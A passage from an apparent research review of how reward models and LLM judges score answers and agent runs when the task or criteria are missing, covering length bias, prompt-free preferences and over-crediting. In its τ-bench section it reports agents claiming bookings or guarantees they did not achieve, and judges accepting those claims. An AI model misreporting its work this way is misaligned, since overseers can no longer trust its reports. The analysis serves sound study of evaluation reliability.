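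They then used the split to choose which pairs to train on. At each step, the program calculates the prompt-free gap for a sample of pairs and trains only on those where the gap is small or negative. The other pairs return to the pool and can be reconsidered a limited number of times. In the biased dataset, this favours pairs in which the winning response is shorter. Average accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, rose from 50.6% to 55.8%.

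In the second dataset, the preferred response depended on the prompt. Mao and colleagues added copies of half the original pairs, swapped the winner and loser in each copy, and appended an instruction about length to its prompt to justify the swap. If the longer response had won originally, the copy's prompt asked for a response "as short as possible". A reward model that uses the prompt can learn both preferences, but one that ignores it sees the same pair labelled both ways. Ordinary training produced a model that tended to prefer the originally rejected responses and scored 46.4% on RewardBench. Their method scored 51.6%, close to the 52.0% from training without the added pairs.

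On ordinary preference data, the method raised RewardBench accuracy from 72% to 82% for a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and from 66% to 75% for one built on Mistral 7B. RRM, an earlier method that adds deliberately mismatched prompts and responses to the training data, reached 77% with Llama and 70% with Mistral.

Mao and colleagues also used the reward models to choose training data for a chatbot, and compared the results on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares the chatbot's answers with those of another model. The benchmark reports a plain win rate and one corrected for judges' tendency to favor long answers. The chatbot trained on data chosen by an ordinary reward model won 38.8% of comparisons, or 30.5% after the correction. The chatbot trained using their method won 42.3%, or 40.6% after the correction. The correction lowered the first chatbot's win rate by 8.3 points and the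 second's by only 1.7, which suggests that the ordinary reward model had been selecting for length even though nobody had planted a bias.

A prompt-free preference about length is easy to detect because words can be counted. Mao and colleagues say that on common datasets, prompt-free preferences may not show up as any specific feature. An improvement on RewardBench shows that reducing these preferences was worthwhile, but it doesn't show what they are beyond length.

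### Scores under one generic prompt

Both studies so far focus on choosing between responses to the same prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied how reward models behave when a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones. They scored each response under its own prompt, under unrelated prompts, and under a fixed generic instruction such as "Please respond."

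Replacing a response's prompt with an unrelated one lowered the six main reward models' scores on the HelpSteer2 dataset by between 1.1 and 3.7 standard deviations on average. When the models scored a response with its own prompt and with four random ones, its own prompt gave the highest score in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

This result may be compatible with the finding by Mao and colleagues that swapping prompts barely changed the gaps between chosen and rejected responses' scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that tests based on reward gaps cancel any shift that the two responses share. For example, if the chosen response scores 5 and the rejected one 3 under the right prompt, and they score 1 and −1 under the wrong one, both have lost 4 points but the gap is still 2. They place *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*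 (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) in the same group of tests, so it would also miss shared shifts. The two sets of findings are compatible if reward models use the prompt to detect that a response is off topic, and then rank the responses largely by their own qualities. This explanation is plausible but still needs checking, because no single reward model in these papers has been through both tests.

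A developer who uses the scores to pick the better of two responses might not notice that the prompt is missing, but one who accepts every response above a fixed score could find that far fewer pass.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than among responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, this share was between 0.34 and 0.64 for the six models, but about zero for human ratings of the same responses. When every response was paired with the same generic instruction, the models' share stayed between 0.44 and 0.59. Responses written for the same original prompt still received similar scores, so the scores must have depended on something those responses had in common.

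Length explains little of this, since adjusting the scores for length under the original prompts lowered the share by at most 0.05. Subject matter and format are likelier explanations, and the responses may contain clues to the missing prompt, as the pupil's solution did. For three of the models, a simple statistical predictor that used the model's internal state under the generic instruction explained between 38% and 65% of the variation in the average scores that prompts had originally received. This means that much of the relevant information was still present. The predictor cannot show whether the model used that information to infer a task or only as a set of learned features.

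Agreement with people did fall sharply when the generic instruction replaced the original prompts. On HelpSteer, an older dataset in which some prompts did attract better responses than others, the correlation between a model's average score for a prompt and the average human rating ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 with the original prompts and from −0.03 to 0.15 with the generic instruction. The models still scored some groups of responses higher than others, but these differences had almost nothing to do with which responses people had found helpful. This is evidence against the idea that a reward model falls back on general helpfulness when the prompt is removed.

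The evidence is weaker than it looks, because "Please respond." is itself a prompt. A detailed recipe or a piece of code is an odd reply to it, so a model could be following the instruction sensibly and still disagree with ratings that people gave under other prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also warn that the generic instruction may produce inputs unlike the models' training data. Small details of format can matter a great deal. For four of the main models, removing a marker that closes the input reduced the penalty for a wrong prompt by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations. An experiment that deletes the task could therefore be measuring the effect of an unfamiliar layout.

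They also tested the generic instruction on two prompted judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The between-prompt share changed by less than 0.06 for both, so the clustering isn't peculiar to reward models. But these judges still had a rating template, which specified what kind of score to give even when the user's request was missing.

The loss of agreement with people matters in practice. In the main experiment in *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had the six reward models score every HelpSteer response with its own prompt, then kept each model's top 30% across all prompts. When they subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt, the ranking within each prompt stayed the same, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The score differences between prompts had therefore been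 improving the selection. If those differences stop tracking human ratings when the prompt is removed, a developer who pools responses from many hidden tasks should expect a worse selection, even if the model still ranks the answers to each task correctly.

### From single answers to agent runs

Every response in these experiments answered a real prompt. The results are therefore relevant to runs whose task is hidden from the judge, since the agent's actions may reveal the task as a solution can reveal its question. They are much less relevant to runs that had no task to recover, such as Run C in the budget folder, where the agent read the files and asked for an instruction.

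Sixteen solutions to one mathematics problem all attempt the same thing, so a model can often rank them by looking for mistakes. The four budget runs, however, differ in what the agent took on, so ranking them is more like ranking answers to four different prompts. In that kind of comparison, the reward models in *Poolwise* stopped agreeing with human ratings when given a generic instruction. If the same happens with agent runs, a judge with no task could score such runs quite consistently and still rank them in an order that no city official would agree with.

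Some of the differences could change the results in either direction. The inputs in *Poolwise* were at most 4,096 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), far shorter than many agent runs. A longer record offers more clues to a hidden task. It also consists largely of tool output that the agent didn't write. Chat replies can't show whether a preference for long answers becomes a preference for long runs. Mistakes may also be harder to see in a run, since the total in Run B comes without the working that a mathematics solution includes.

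Xu and colleagues cut off the end of all the candidate solutions to a question in the same way before ranking them. The poor results show that the first half of a solution is a weak guide to whether the answer will be right. The experiment doesn't test whether a reward model favours finished work as such, because all the candidates were cut. Testing that would require comparing a finished solution that contains a mistake with an unfinished one that is correct so far.

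If a judge still prefers the same agent runs after a developer deletes the task from its prompt, that doesn't show it has understood what the agents were for. The same stability appeared in the chat experiments, in a reward model whose preferences hardly depended on the prompt in the first place. Swapping in a different task is a stronger check, and it works on agent runs too if the developer looks at the scores themselves as well as the gaps between them.

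One condition in *Poolwise* more closely resembles a long agent run. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took conversations with several turns, removed everything before the user's last message and scored the final response again. Scores from all seventeen models they tested this way shifted by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations. An agent's instruction usually comes at the beginning of the record, so a developer who trims the start of a long run to fit it into the judge's input could delete the task by accident.

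## Experiments that remove the criteria from a judge's instructions

A prompted judge usually receives criteria as well as a task. Some researchers have shortened or removed the criteria, and others have had the model write its own. In all these experiments, the judge still saw the user's request or a description of the task, and it scored single responses rather than agent runs. The results therefore concern how a judge makes up for missing criteria when it knows what the work was for.

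### The purpose in the standard prompt

A widely copied judge prompt comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It presents the text as an AI assistant's response to a user's question and has the judge score it from 1 to 10, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. *FLASK* (2023), which tests language models skill by skill, uses nearly the same wording with a five-point scale and a reference answer. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) also bases its prompts on the MT-Bench prompt, and the agent judge in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* uses the same six criteria.

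Suppose a developer pastes Run C from the budget folder into this prompt and leaves the question blank. The prompt still mentions a user and an assistant and instructs the judge to reward depth, creativity and detail. In Run C, the agent read the files and asked for an instruction, so the run has little of these qualities. The prompt alone would lead to a low score, so the score would be almost no evidence of the judge's default purpose.

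Other stock prompts would affect the scores differently. Under the prompt in *ReIFE* (2024), asking for clarification counts as more helpful than answering on assumptions when a request is ambiguous, which should favour Run C. The template in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) grades level of detail, and its lowest grade is for a conclusion without an explanation, which could count against the rough note in Run A. That template also has the judge add criteria to suit the query and decide their weights, so the judge supplies part of the standard, but only after reading a general list.

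Mahan and colleagues give an example in which such a list seems to outweigh the request. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark." The other names sharks, whales and dolphins. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, goes through the six considerations in order and picks the longer answer, crediting it with more depth and detail, although the user asked for two animals. After Mahan and colleagues trained the same model on preference data, it picked the shorter answer. They chose this case to illustrate the benefit of their training, so it can't show how common the mistake is. But if the list can outweigh a request the judge was given, it should have even more influence when there is no request.

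### A bare request for quality

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, came closer to removing the criteria. With their generic prompt, the judge scores the quality of the response from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good) without being given any criteria. The prompt still describes the task and mentions a user and an AI assistant. A second prompt adds the name of one criterion, such as "Logicality". A third also defines the criterion and describes what earns each score. For example, a story full of absurd things gets a 1 for logicality.

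The researchers also tried using perplexity instead of a judging prompt. Perplexity measures how improbable the words of a text are under the model, and it tends to be low for text that resembles the model's training data. The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with human ratings across eight datasets, including summaries, stories, conversations and reasoning problems. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

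| Model | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Mistral | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

In tests on models that are now old, GPT-4 Turbo gained a little from the name of the criterion and almost nothing from the rubric, and Phi-3 did worse with the rubric than with the name alone. Murugadoss and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 already largely agrees with people about how to evaluate.

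That conclusion seems too generous. A correlation of 0.47 accounts for only about 22% of the variation in human ratings, so most of what the judge and the human raters were responding to remains unknown. The raters also scored each criterion, such as fluency or coherence, separately. If people who like a summary tend to rate it higher on every criterion, a judge's overall impression could correlate fairly well with all of the scores, even if the judge didn't distinguish the criteria.

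The perplexity results raise the possibility that judges simply prefer familiar text, which would fit the learned-features account. For criteria about writing quality, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, against 0.44 for prompted scores. It did much worse on other material, such as a set of reasoning problems where its correlation was 0.159, against 0.294 for the generic prompt, so familiarity can't be all that the judges were scoring. Two measures can also each correlate with human ratings without correlating with each other, so a direct test would compare a model's perplexity with its own generic scores.

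### When the judge's preference conflicts with the criterion

If a judge has preferences of its own, they should interfere with its judgments when the prompt asks for something else. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect with a benchmark of 3,725 comparisons between two responses, covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each comparison comes with a written criterion, and human annotators decided which response met it better. In one example, two responses describe a gardening video, and the criterion is coherent chronological order. The annotators chose the response that follows the order of events, although the other mentions more of the products on screen.

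Jin and colleagues first had models choose between the responses without seeing the criterion. They then grouped the comparisons by whether this choice matched or conflicted with the human label, showed the models the criterion, and measured accuracy in each group. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was on average 26.32% lower in the conflict group, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 18.50% lower.

Jin and colleagues do not say whether these are percentage-point or relative drops, and they do not give the accuracies for the two groups. If GPT-4o-mini had been right 80% of the time in the matching group, it would have been right in the conflict group 53.7% of the time with a percentage-point drop, or 58.9% with a relative one. A judge that ignored the criterion and repeated its earlier choices would score 100% in the matching group and 0% in the conflict group, while a judge that followed the criterion perfectly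 would show no drop. On either reading, these two models mostly changed their choice when the criterion required it, but not always.

Some of the drop may reflect how hard the comparisons are rather than the judge's preferences. When one response is plainly better, a model will probably choose it with or without a criterion, so the easy comparisons end up in the matching group and the hard ones in the conflict group. The benchmark's text pairs have 2.7 criteria each on average, so a researcher could avoid this problem by taking a single pair with criteria that favour different responses and testing whether the judge follows one criterion more readily than the other.

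The experiment shows at most that the judges had some preference before they saw the criterion, not what that preference was. Jin and colleagues report one sign of where such preferences come from. Training a model on general preference data alone lowered its accuracy on the text comparisons from 61.4% to 54.9%, whereas training that also included written criteria raised it to 75.3%.

### The user a judge imagines

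The best answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the person asking has high blood pressure. A judge that sees only the question must either assume something about the person or apply a standard that ignores them. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) found in *Contextualized Evaluations* that such questions are common. GPT-4o labelled 76% of 3,580 queries from five benchmarks as open-ended and 18% as incomplete.

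For 1,881 of these queries, language models wrote follow-up questions with possible answers, such as whether the user has hypertension. Malaviya and colleagues then had judges compare answers from pairs of chatbots, first without seeing this context and then with it. The chatbots did not see the context in either case. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each chatbot won by majority vote among five model judges. The remaining comparisons were ties.

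| Chatbots | Judges without context | Judges with context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39.1 / 53.0 | 53.7 / 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | 47.4 / 47.1 | 44.9 / 54.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | 55.2 / 39.2 | 46.7 / 52.9 |

When context was added, the model judges' preferred model changed in all three pairs, though Claude and Llama had been nearly tied without it. Human judges, who saw 100 queries for each pair, preferred the same model with and without the context. If the model judges had already been assuming users much like those in the added context, the context should have made less difference.

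Agreement among the model judges also rose by 8 to 11 percentage points when they had the context. Without it, they can't all have been assuming the same user and applying the same standard. A developer who replaces one judge model with another might therefore change the purpose assumed by default without editing the prompt.

Besides describing a person, the context contained criteria, because some of the follow-up answers specified the length, format or level of detail that the user wanted. Malaviya and colleagues suspect that model judges check the items one by one, which would explain why ties in the GPT-4o comparison fell from 7.9% to 0.3%. So part of the change in the table may come from giving the judges a checklist.

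The experiment that bears most directly on an imagined user tested the chatbot that answers. GPT-4o answered queries without context, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of people. The answers suited people with a basic understanding of the subject better than they suited experts. They also seemed to suit Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged users best. Human ratings of a small sample correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture but only 0.28 for income, so the finding about income is weak.

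A model that writes for a certain kind of user may well imagine the same user when it judges, but this experiment doesn't test that. A researcher could have a judge score the same answers once with no user described, then again for each of several described users. The description that produces scores closest to the first set would be the best candidate for the user the judge imagines. For the budget folder, the candidates might be an official preparing for the vote and an official who wants the files left alone.

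### Criteria that models write for themselves

Researchers can also ask the model directly for its criteria. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) did this with five models, using the GER-Eval framework. The models wrote criteria, with definitions and scoring scales, for judging assistant responses, conversations, news summaries and biomedical summaries. In a separate step, the models scored texts with those criteria.

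Given only a task description, the models wrote between five and six criteria per dataset on average. Depending on the model, 67% to 92% of the distinct criteria matched one that people had written for the same dataset. The models often listed coherence, fluency and informativeness, and they added social qualities such as empathy and politeness for conversations and assistant responses. When Siro and colleagues supplied examples, the criteria became more specific to the task. A model given neither a task description nor examples might default to generic criteria, although GER-Eval always included the description.

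A model might use these criteria when it judges, or it might only know that people list them. Siro and colleagues tested how steadily models applied the criteria by comparing scores given with the rubric alone to scores given after the model had seen some scored samples. A simple average of their published figures across models and datasets puts agreement between the two sets of scores at 69% with self-written criteria and 71% with human ones. If the self-written criteria described a standard the model already held, we would expect it to apply them more steadily than the human ones. The comparison is rough because the self-written and human criteria differ in number and scale.

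The models' agreement with human ratings depended more on the kind of criterion than on who wrote it. With human-written criteria, the models' scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.8 to 0.9 for conversations and assistant responses, but below 0.3 for biomedical summaries. Siro and colleagues attribute the lower correlation to criteria that depend on facts, which were harder for the models to assess than clarity or engagement.

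### Verdicts that the criteria do not explain

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own scores on the stated criteria. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult queries that people had put to chatbots. Four judge models compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judges then considered how much each criterion should count for the subject and gave an overall verdict.

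The first of their two measures, *schematic adherence*, starts from the equation

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + ε

where o is the overall verdict, the f's are the five criterion scores, the β's are weights estimated from the data, and ε is whatever remains. Feuer and colleagues also fitted a more flexible version with squares and products of the scores, which allows style to count for more when an answer is also correct, for example. Schematic adherence is the share of the variation in verdicts that the better of the two equations explains. The unexplained share was large for most judges:

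| Judge | Verdict variation unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Hidden criteria are only one possible source of the unexplained part. The prompt invited the judges to weigh the criteria differently for different subjects, which an equation with one set of weights can't capture. The software also recorded "no preference" when it failed to extract a verdict from a judge's reply, which weakens the link between the verdicts and the criterion scores. Some of the rest may be random. Repeating each comparison several times would help distinguish random variation from hidden criteria, because a hidden criterion should shift the verdict in the same direction each time.

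The second measure, *psychometric validity*, is based on psychological testing and averages three quantities. Cronbach's alpha is high when scores that should reflect the same quality rise and fall together. The cross-loading ratio is high when each criterion mainly follows its own underlying factor. The third quantity is high when different criteria give different results, and the judges clearly did poorly on it. In one set of comparisons, the average rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93.

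Correctness and completeness scores ought to correlate, because good chatbots are often better in several ways. Conciseness and completeness scores should differ more often than they did, since adding material makes an answer longer. The most likely explanation is that the judges formed a general impression and based all five scores on it. Having them score each criterion separately changed the raw scores a great deal but not the chatbots' ranking, so the correlation doesn't come only from asking for all the scores in one reply. The judges' general impression may be closer to a default purpose than any of the five criteria.

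A developer who looks only at the final leaderboard would miss this. Arena-Hard Auto converts verdicts into chess-style ratings, after which the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation.

### Naming a criterion and applying it

The reasons judges write have the same weakness as their criterion scores. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o classify these reasons, and those about style, tone, length and other surface features were 5 to 7 percentage points less common when the judges had context. This is some evidence that judges rely more on stylistic tastes when they know little about the user. But a judge with context has more to mention, so its reasons could change more than the basis of its verdicts does.

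An older test by Zheng and colleagues compares a stated criterion with judges' actual choices. Their prompt for comparing two answers tells the judge not to let length influence it. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each one with a reworded copy of its own list, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. All three judges received the same instruction, so reading it would not reveal which ones rewarded length.

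The other test involved accuracy, one of the criteria listed in the standard prompt. In one problem, a customer buys books for a total of $280, and the two answers give $115 and $295. GPT-4 endorsed $295, writing out the sum of $100, $90 and $90 and giving that as the total. When Zheng and colleagues gave it the problem without the answers, it got $280. Across ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements. That number fell to 6 when the prompt had it solve the problem first and to 3 when it had a reference answer.

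Current models would probably get the bookshop sum right, but in a long agent run, where the figures are scattered over many files, they could still fail to do checks they are capable of. If a judge ranks Run B first and cites its accuracy, the citation shows that the judge associates accuracy with good work, but not that it added up the register or that accuracy decided the ranking. Changing a criterion and seeing whether the verdict changes, as Jin and colleagues did, gives better evidence of what a judge uses than any list it gives.

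## Whether judges look for a finished task in an agent's run

The judge in *AgentHorizon* that approved nearly every run without seeing the instruction may have been looking for a finished piece of work. Most of the other evidence is indirect, because it comes from judges that were given the task and told to decide whether the agent succeeded. Those judges might not look for completion if they weren't told to, but their mistakes can still show what they accept as a sign of it.

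### Taking the agent's word for it

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studies over-crediting on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations about airline bookings and shop orders. After each conversation, a program compares the final database with the correct one, so the recorded outcome doesn't depend on what the agent wrote.

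A judge with a generic rubric passed three failed runs, scoring them between 0.85 and 0.90 out of 1. In the first, the booking tool returned the error "payment amount does not add up", but the agent reported that it had made the booking. That error was in the record the judge read, so the judge had the evidence it needed to fail the run. In the second, the agent explained how much a customer would save by downgrading but never made the change. In the third, the agent promised, without verifying the order, that a certificate was immediately available.

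In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù and colleagues describe a different mistake. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart, reported finding it, and stopped without buying it. The judge wrote that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal. The agent had not claimed to have bought anything, so the judge wasn't repeating its words. The judge seems to have assumed the purchase, which is closer to expecting a finished task than to trusting the agent.

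Lù and colleagues also varied what a GPT-4o mini judge could see of the final web page. When it had a screenshot, 64.5% of the runs it accepted were real successes. When it had neither a screenshot nor a text outline of the page, it relied on the agent's actions and stated reasoning, and the figure was 60.7%. The final page often shows whether an agent succeeded, but seeing it raised the judge's precision by less than four percentage points. The judge may have relied on the agent's account in both conditions, although the list of actions also contains clues to the outcome. Removing the agent's reasoning while keeping the page would test this more directly.

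### Evolving a rubric from true outcomes

Quinn and colleagues tried to reduce over-crediting by changing only the judge's rubric. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both produced and judged the runs. They searched for a better rubric, starting from a generic one in the style of G-Eval, a widely used method in which people write the criteria and a model applies them.

The judge scored a few training runs at a time. A model then revised the rubric using the runs that the judge had got wrong and their true outcomes. Quinn and colleagues told the model to describe evidence that a reader could observe in a run, without mentioning the outcome labels. After about 200 judging calls, they kept the rubric that agreed best with the true outcomes of 26 separate validation runs. They then tested it on 62 runs of tasks not used in the search.

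The winning rubric had five criteria: authenticating the customer, verifying the order, fulfilling the request with the customer's explicit confirmation, using tools without errors, and communicating clearly. The table compares it with two versions of the generic rubric, one of which included four labelled runs as examples.

| Judge's instructions | Successful runs passed (of 10) | Failed runs passed (of 52) |
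|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 2 | 9 |
| Generic rubric and four examples | 3 | 17 |
| Evolved rubric | 2 | 6 |

The evolved rubric cut false passes by a third, although the paper describes the reduction as roughly half. It disagreed with the generic rubric only on the three runs described above, and was right each time. But if the two rubrics were equally good, all three disagreements would still favor the same rubric a quarter of the time. On WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must buy a product matching a description, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47 failed runs.

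Neither rubric made the model a good judge of τ-bench runs. With the generic rubric, it passed 20% of the successful runs and 17% of the failed ones, so a pass was almost no evidence of success. The selection method may also have favoured strict rubrics. Only 4 of the 26 validation runs were successes, so a rubric that failed every run would have matched 22 outcomes, two more than the selected rubric did.

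The rubric's wording doesn't fully explain the corrections either. For the booking with the payment error, the judge marked authentication as the main criterion violated, although the problem was the payment. When Quinn and colleagues removed the criterion about fulfilling the request, the judge passed one more failed run, and when they removed the one about tools, it passed one fewer. A difference of one run is too small to show which criterion matters.

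Quinn and colleagues blame over-crediting on fluent, confident narration, especially in the harder airline conversations. The generic judge passed 7 of the 16 failed airline runs, compared with 2 of the 36 failed shop runs. But eight of those failed airline runs came from an agent design that they describe as more fluent, and the judge passed 3 of them, so it must have passed 4 of the 8 from the plainer design. The difference is too small to mean much, but it doesn't support the idea that fluency caused the mistakes. The agent's claim of success may matter more than how well it writes.

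This judge also wasn't lenient. It passed only 11 of the 62 runs with the generic rubric, whereas approval in *AgentHorizon* was nearly total. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but one plausible reason for the difference is that a stated request gives a judge grounds for failing a run. A no-task judge that reads "the work is complete" at the end of Run B in the budget folder has no request to check that claim against.

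### Success, side effects and repetition

If judges only looked for completion, they would have trouble assessing anything else about a run. *AgentRewardBench*, by Lù and colleagues, put the same three questions to experts and judges, so its results can be used to check this. The table gives the results for the GPT-4o judge that was best at recognising success. Precision is the share of the runs flagged by the judge that the experts also flagged, and recall is the share of the runs flagged by the experts that the judge also flagged.

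| Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent achieve the goal? | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Did it take unnecessary actions that could have side effects? | 7.7% | 91.7% |
| Did it loop without making progress? | 80.4% | 96.9% |

The judge recognised loops better than it recognised success, so it could assess at least one aspect of conduct well when the prompt asked about it. If it judges runs by task completion by default, that isn't because it can't notice anything else.

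The judge's answers about side effects were nearly useless. Based on the published percentages, experts found side effects in about 72 runs, while the judge flagged roughly 860, most of the test set. It may have objected to any untidy step, even a harmless one. A Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge was more selective, but only 14% of its flags were correct and it missed about two-thirds of the real cases.

A reader can tell that an agent clicking the same disabled button ten times is stuck, even without knowing its task. A purchase is harder to assess because it may be the goal or a costly mistake. Without a stated task, a judge would probably still recognise loops but lose much of its basis for assessing success. Repetition might then count for more in the overall score, which would make the judge appear to favour tidy conduct. Lù and colleagues always gave the judge the goal, so their results can't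 confirm this.

### Whether a longer run looks more complete

A judge might also take the length of a run as a sign that the agent did the work. To measure this bias, *BabelJudge* proposes appending redundant copies of steps to a correct run and having a judge choose between the original and the padded version. The bias is the share of choices that go to the padded version. Another proposed test cuts a run off at the midpoint, which should show whether a judge notices that the agent never finished.

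The paper reports no results from either test. Its measurements come from Qwen2.5-7B comparing ordinary text answers, some of them padded with repeated sentences. The model preferred the padded answer in 7.5% of judgements in English, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. Each percentage is based on 40 judgements made from ten original answers, so the model chose the padded answer three times in English and ten times in Hindi. It usually rejected the padding in all four languages, so even for text this is weak evidence of a preference for length.

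The customer-service runs support the same conclusion. The generic judge in the study by Quinn and colleagues passed 5 of the 18 failed runs in the shortest group and none of the 17 in the longest. Long failed runs may contain more visible errors, or the agent may be less likely to end them with a confident claim. Either way, this judge did not conclude that the agent had finished just because a run was long.

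The proposed tests are also limited as evidence of what purpose a judge assumes. *BabelJudge* includes the task in the judge's input, and a judge that rewards helpfulness should prefer the whole run to the half run, just as a judge that rewards completion would. The padded version is more informative because its extra steps don't help anyone or complete any more of the task. A judge that preferred it would be rewarding length, or perhaps visible effort.

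### Judges with milestones and subgoals

Judges can look past whether a task seems finished when someone tells them in detail what the work required. In *AgentVidBench*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 questions about videos, with 26 possible answers per question, and had people list the evidence needed to answer each one as a set of milestones. Most questions have four or five milestones. For a question about a laptop, one milestone is finding the close-up where the text on the screen's frame is legible, and another is reading the model code there as CF-19.

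The judge receives the question, the possible answers, the milestones and the run, but not the correct answer. It scores the run on five qualities: whether the agent understood the task, gathered the necessary evidence, based its observations on the video, checked enough of the video, and drew its answer from what it had found. An and colleagues then combine the five scores into one score from 0 to 1.

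The systems' average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.79. A judge that rewarded visible completion should have scored them similarly, because every run is supposed to end with an answer. Even with the same underlying model, GPT-5, the average was 0.33 when the agent alternated between tools on a fixed schedule and 0.76 when it could choose what to inspect. An and colleagues also report that in controlled experiments the judge penalised real gaps in the evidence but not differences in how the tools logged their output.

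This is good evidence that any preference judges have for completion is too weak to override a detailed prompt. It is much weaker evidence about judges given no task, because the milestones contain a large part of the solution. The judge for the laptop question has the model code in its prompt and only needs to check whether the agent found it. A judge of Run B would be in a similar position if its prompt gave the correct total for the register.

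Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked for a more varied set of judgements in *OSWORLD-PRO*. They divided 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, and the agent generally has to complete each one before starting the next. For every step of a run, the judge identifies the subgoal, decides whether it is feasible, and then decides whether the step made progress on the subgoal and whether the step completed it. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol, the best judge in the study, with a second human annotator. The scores average performance on "yes" and "no" answers, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common one.

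| Judgement about a step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal it aimed at | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether that subgoal was feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Whether the step made progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether it completed the subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |

Each answer counts only if the judge got the previous one right, so the last figure leaves out many difficult steps. But over whole runs, the judge also agreed with the annotators in 94.1% of cases about which subgoals the agent had completed, close to the second annotator's 95.6%. Recent judges can therefore recognise completion well when the subgoals are explicit, and the poor precision in *AgentRewardBench* may be partly due to older models and less specific goals.

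The judge was weak at recognising impossible subgoals, such as one that required a menu option that did not exist. Annotators marked feasibility as "no" in 15.3% of cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting. Wang and colleagues note that feasibility is partly subjective, since a missing option may just be in a menu that nobody has opened yet. Still, more reasoning made the judge more willing to assume that the subgoal was achievable. If judges make a similar assumption about runs with no task, they may assume there was something to finish and treat an agent that stopped and asked for an instruction, as in Run C, as having given up.

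A run can also earn a high completion score despite wasted work. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. A judge that scored only completion would give that run full marks, while one that scored tidy conduct should mark it down.

### Tasks written after the run

Some developers turn no-task runs into training data by having a model write a task for them afterwards. NNetNav, which Murty and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for agents that browse websites:

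1. A language model explores a website without an assigned task.
2. A model describes how the page changed after each action.
3. At intervals, a model uses these descriptions to write an instruction that the agent could have been following, such as "Find the cheapest kettle and add it to the cart."
4. A judge rates from 1 to 5 how well the run carries out that instruction, and a rating of 4 or 5 counts as success.
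5. If the run so far does not amount to a meaningful task, the system abandons it. Otherwise the agent continues, and the finished run joins the training data together with its instruction.

The judge therefore always has a task when it scores a run. It looks for completion because the developers wrote that purpose into the pipeline, so the runs it accepts are not evidence of what it would reward by default. In the earlier formula for inferred purposes, the pipeline puts all the weight on one purpose, chosen to fit the run.

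When a model writes the instruction from what the agent did, some kinds of failure become almost impossible to detect, because the instruction tends to leave out whatever the agent forgot. For example, an agent that meant to buy a kettle but only added it to the cart has failed, yet its run fully satisfies the instruction "add a kettle to the cart". This is harmless if the aim is to collect correct examples of instructions and matching actions, but the rating doesn't measure how useful the run was.

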